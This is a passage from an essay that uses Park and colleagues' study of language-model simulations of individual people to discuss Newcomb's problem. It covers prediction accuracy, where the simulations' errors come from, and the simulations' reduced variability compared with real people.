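| Language model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
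| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation without special training is about 92% as accurate as people's own second answers. Simulations from the interview alone got 69.4% of answers right with the full transcript, and still got 67.1% right when a random 80% of each transcript was removed.

The statistical model did almost as well without simulating anybody. It learned from about 840 other people how answers to one question correlate with answers to others, so it resembles a Predictor who sorts people into types. This supports Neal's view that only very high accuracy would require a detailed simulation. Unlike the statistical model, the language-model simulations can predict answers to a question nobody has asked before.

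Much of the accuracy comes from questions that most people answer the same way, which doesn't count under Neal's requirement that a predictor be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Park and colleagues simulated 200 of the participants without giving the model any information about them, which shows its default answers. When simulations based on interviews or surveys differed from the default, they matched the person's real answer 62% to 67% of the time, while the default matched it at most 25% of the time, so the simulations clearly reflect something about individuals. But these figures measure how often an unusual forecast is right, and Neal's requirement also concerns how often people who make an unusual choice are forecast correctly.

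### How much the simulations miss

For yes/no questions, the formula for repeated answers shows that the ceiling on accuracy is probably higher than the 79.5%, so there may be more than a few points left to gain. People gave the same answer to these questions 88.4% of the time, so a Predictor who knew everything stable about them could be right between 88.4% and 93.8% of the time. The best simulation without special training was right 83.8% of the time, and the specially trained model was right 86.1% of the time.

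Park and colleagues' correlations allow a rough estimate of where the remaining errors come from. Suppose each answer consists of a stable part and a passing part that is independent of it. The correlation between a person's two answers then gives the share of the differences between people that is stable. The square of the correlation between simulated and real answers gives the share that the simulation predicts. For simulations based on the interview alone, this works out as follows:

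| Type of answer | Predicted | Stable but missed | Not stable over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with a scale of answers | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Yes/no survey questions | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Personality scores | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Choices in economic games | 1% | 43% | 56% |

The "stable but missed" column measures ignorance, because it reflects facts about the person that were left out of the interview or that the model failed to use. The last column combines chance with passing moods and real changes of opinion, so it is again an upper limit on what chance could explain. On survey questions and personality, ignorance accounts for about 64% to 80% of what the simulation fails to predict.

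More information about the person improves the simulation's predictions, as a better scanner should. When the simulation also gets the person's other survey answers, the predicted share rises to about 41% for questions with a scale and 58% for yes/no questions. The gain comes entirely from the part the simulation had previously failed to predict.

The games are the closest of these tests to Newcomb's problem, since players choose between sums of money and the result often depends on someone else. They were also the tests where simulation failed: on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices when they played again differed from their first choices by 0.21.

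Part of the problem is a bias in the model. The simulated players tended to choose what would earn the most money. In a game where players can send money to a stranger who may return some of it, real people sent 68% on average and simulated people sent 52%. Training the other language model on other participants' choices reversed the error, and that model sent 90%. Adding random numbers centered on zero wouldn't correct either error.

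The trained model's average error in the games was only 0.24, but it got this result by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone, like a Predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody.

### Whether simulated answers vary as much as real ones

Simulated people differ from each other less than real people do. For each survey question, Park and colleagues divided the spread of the simulated answers by the spread of the real ones. The ratio was 0.70 for simulations based on age, race and similar facts, 0.87 for those based on interviews and surveys, and 0.90 for the specially trained model.

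This isn't necessarily a fault in a Predictor who always forecasts each person's more likely answer, but it can mislead researchers who use simulations to plan experiments. Park and colleagues also simulated five published experiments. Their simulations based on interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, partly because the simulated answers varied too little. One of the experiments needs 94 people in each group, given the size of the real effect. Researchers who planned it using the simulated effect would recruit only 25 per group and would probably miss the effect.

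When Park and colleagues simulated 200 people twice, the correlation between the two sets of survey answers was 0.98 or 0.99. When real people answered twice over two weeks, it was 0.76 on questions with a scale and 0.88 on yes/no questions. Two runs of a simulation nearly always agree, but a run matches the person's answers only about 73% of the time. The simulations therefore fail the exchangeability check for a blurred scan, which requires two runs to agree with each other only as often as a run agrees with the real person.

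A Predictor that ran such a simulation 101 times would get almost the same answer every time and might wrongly conclude that the answer was nearly certain. To get useful probabilities, it would have to vary the runs in the right way. For example, it could give each run a different plausible set of the facts that the interview left out, and add enough variation at the moment of answering to match how often real people change their minds.
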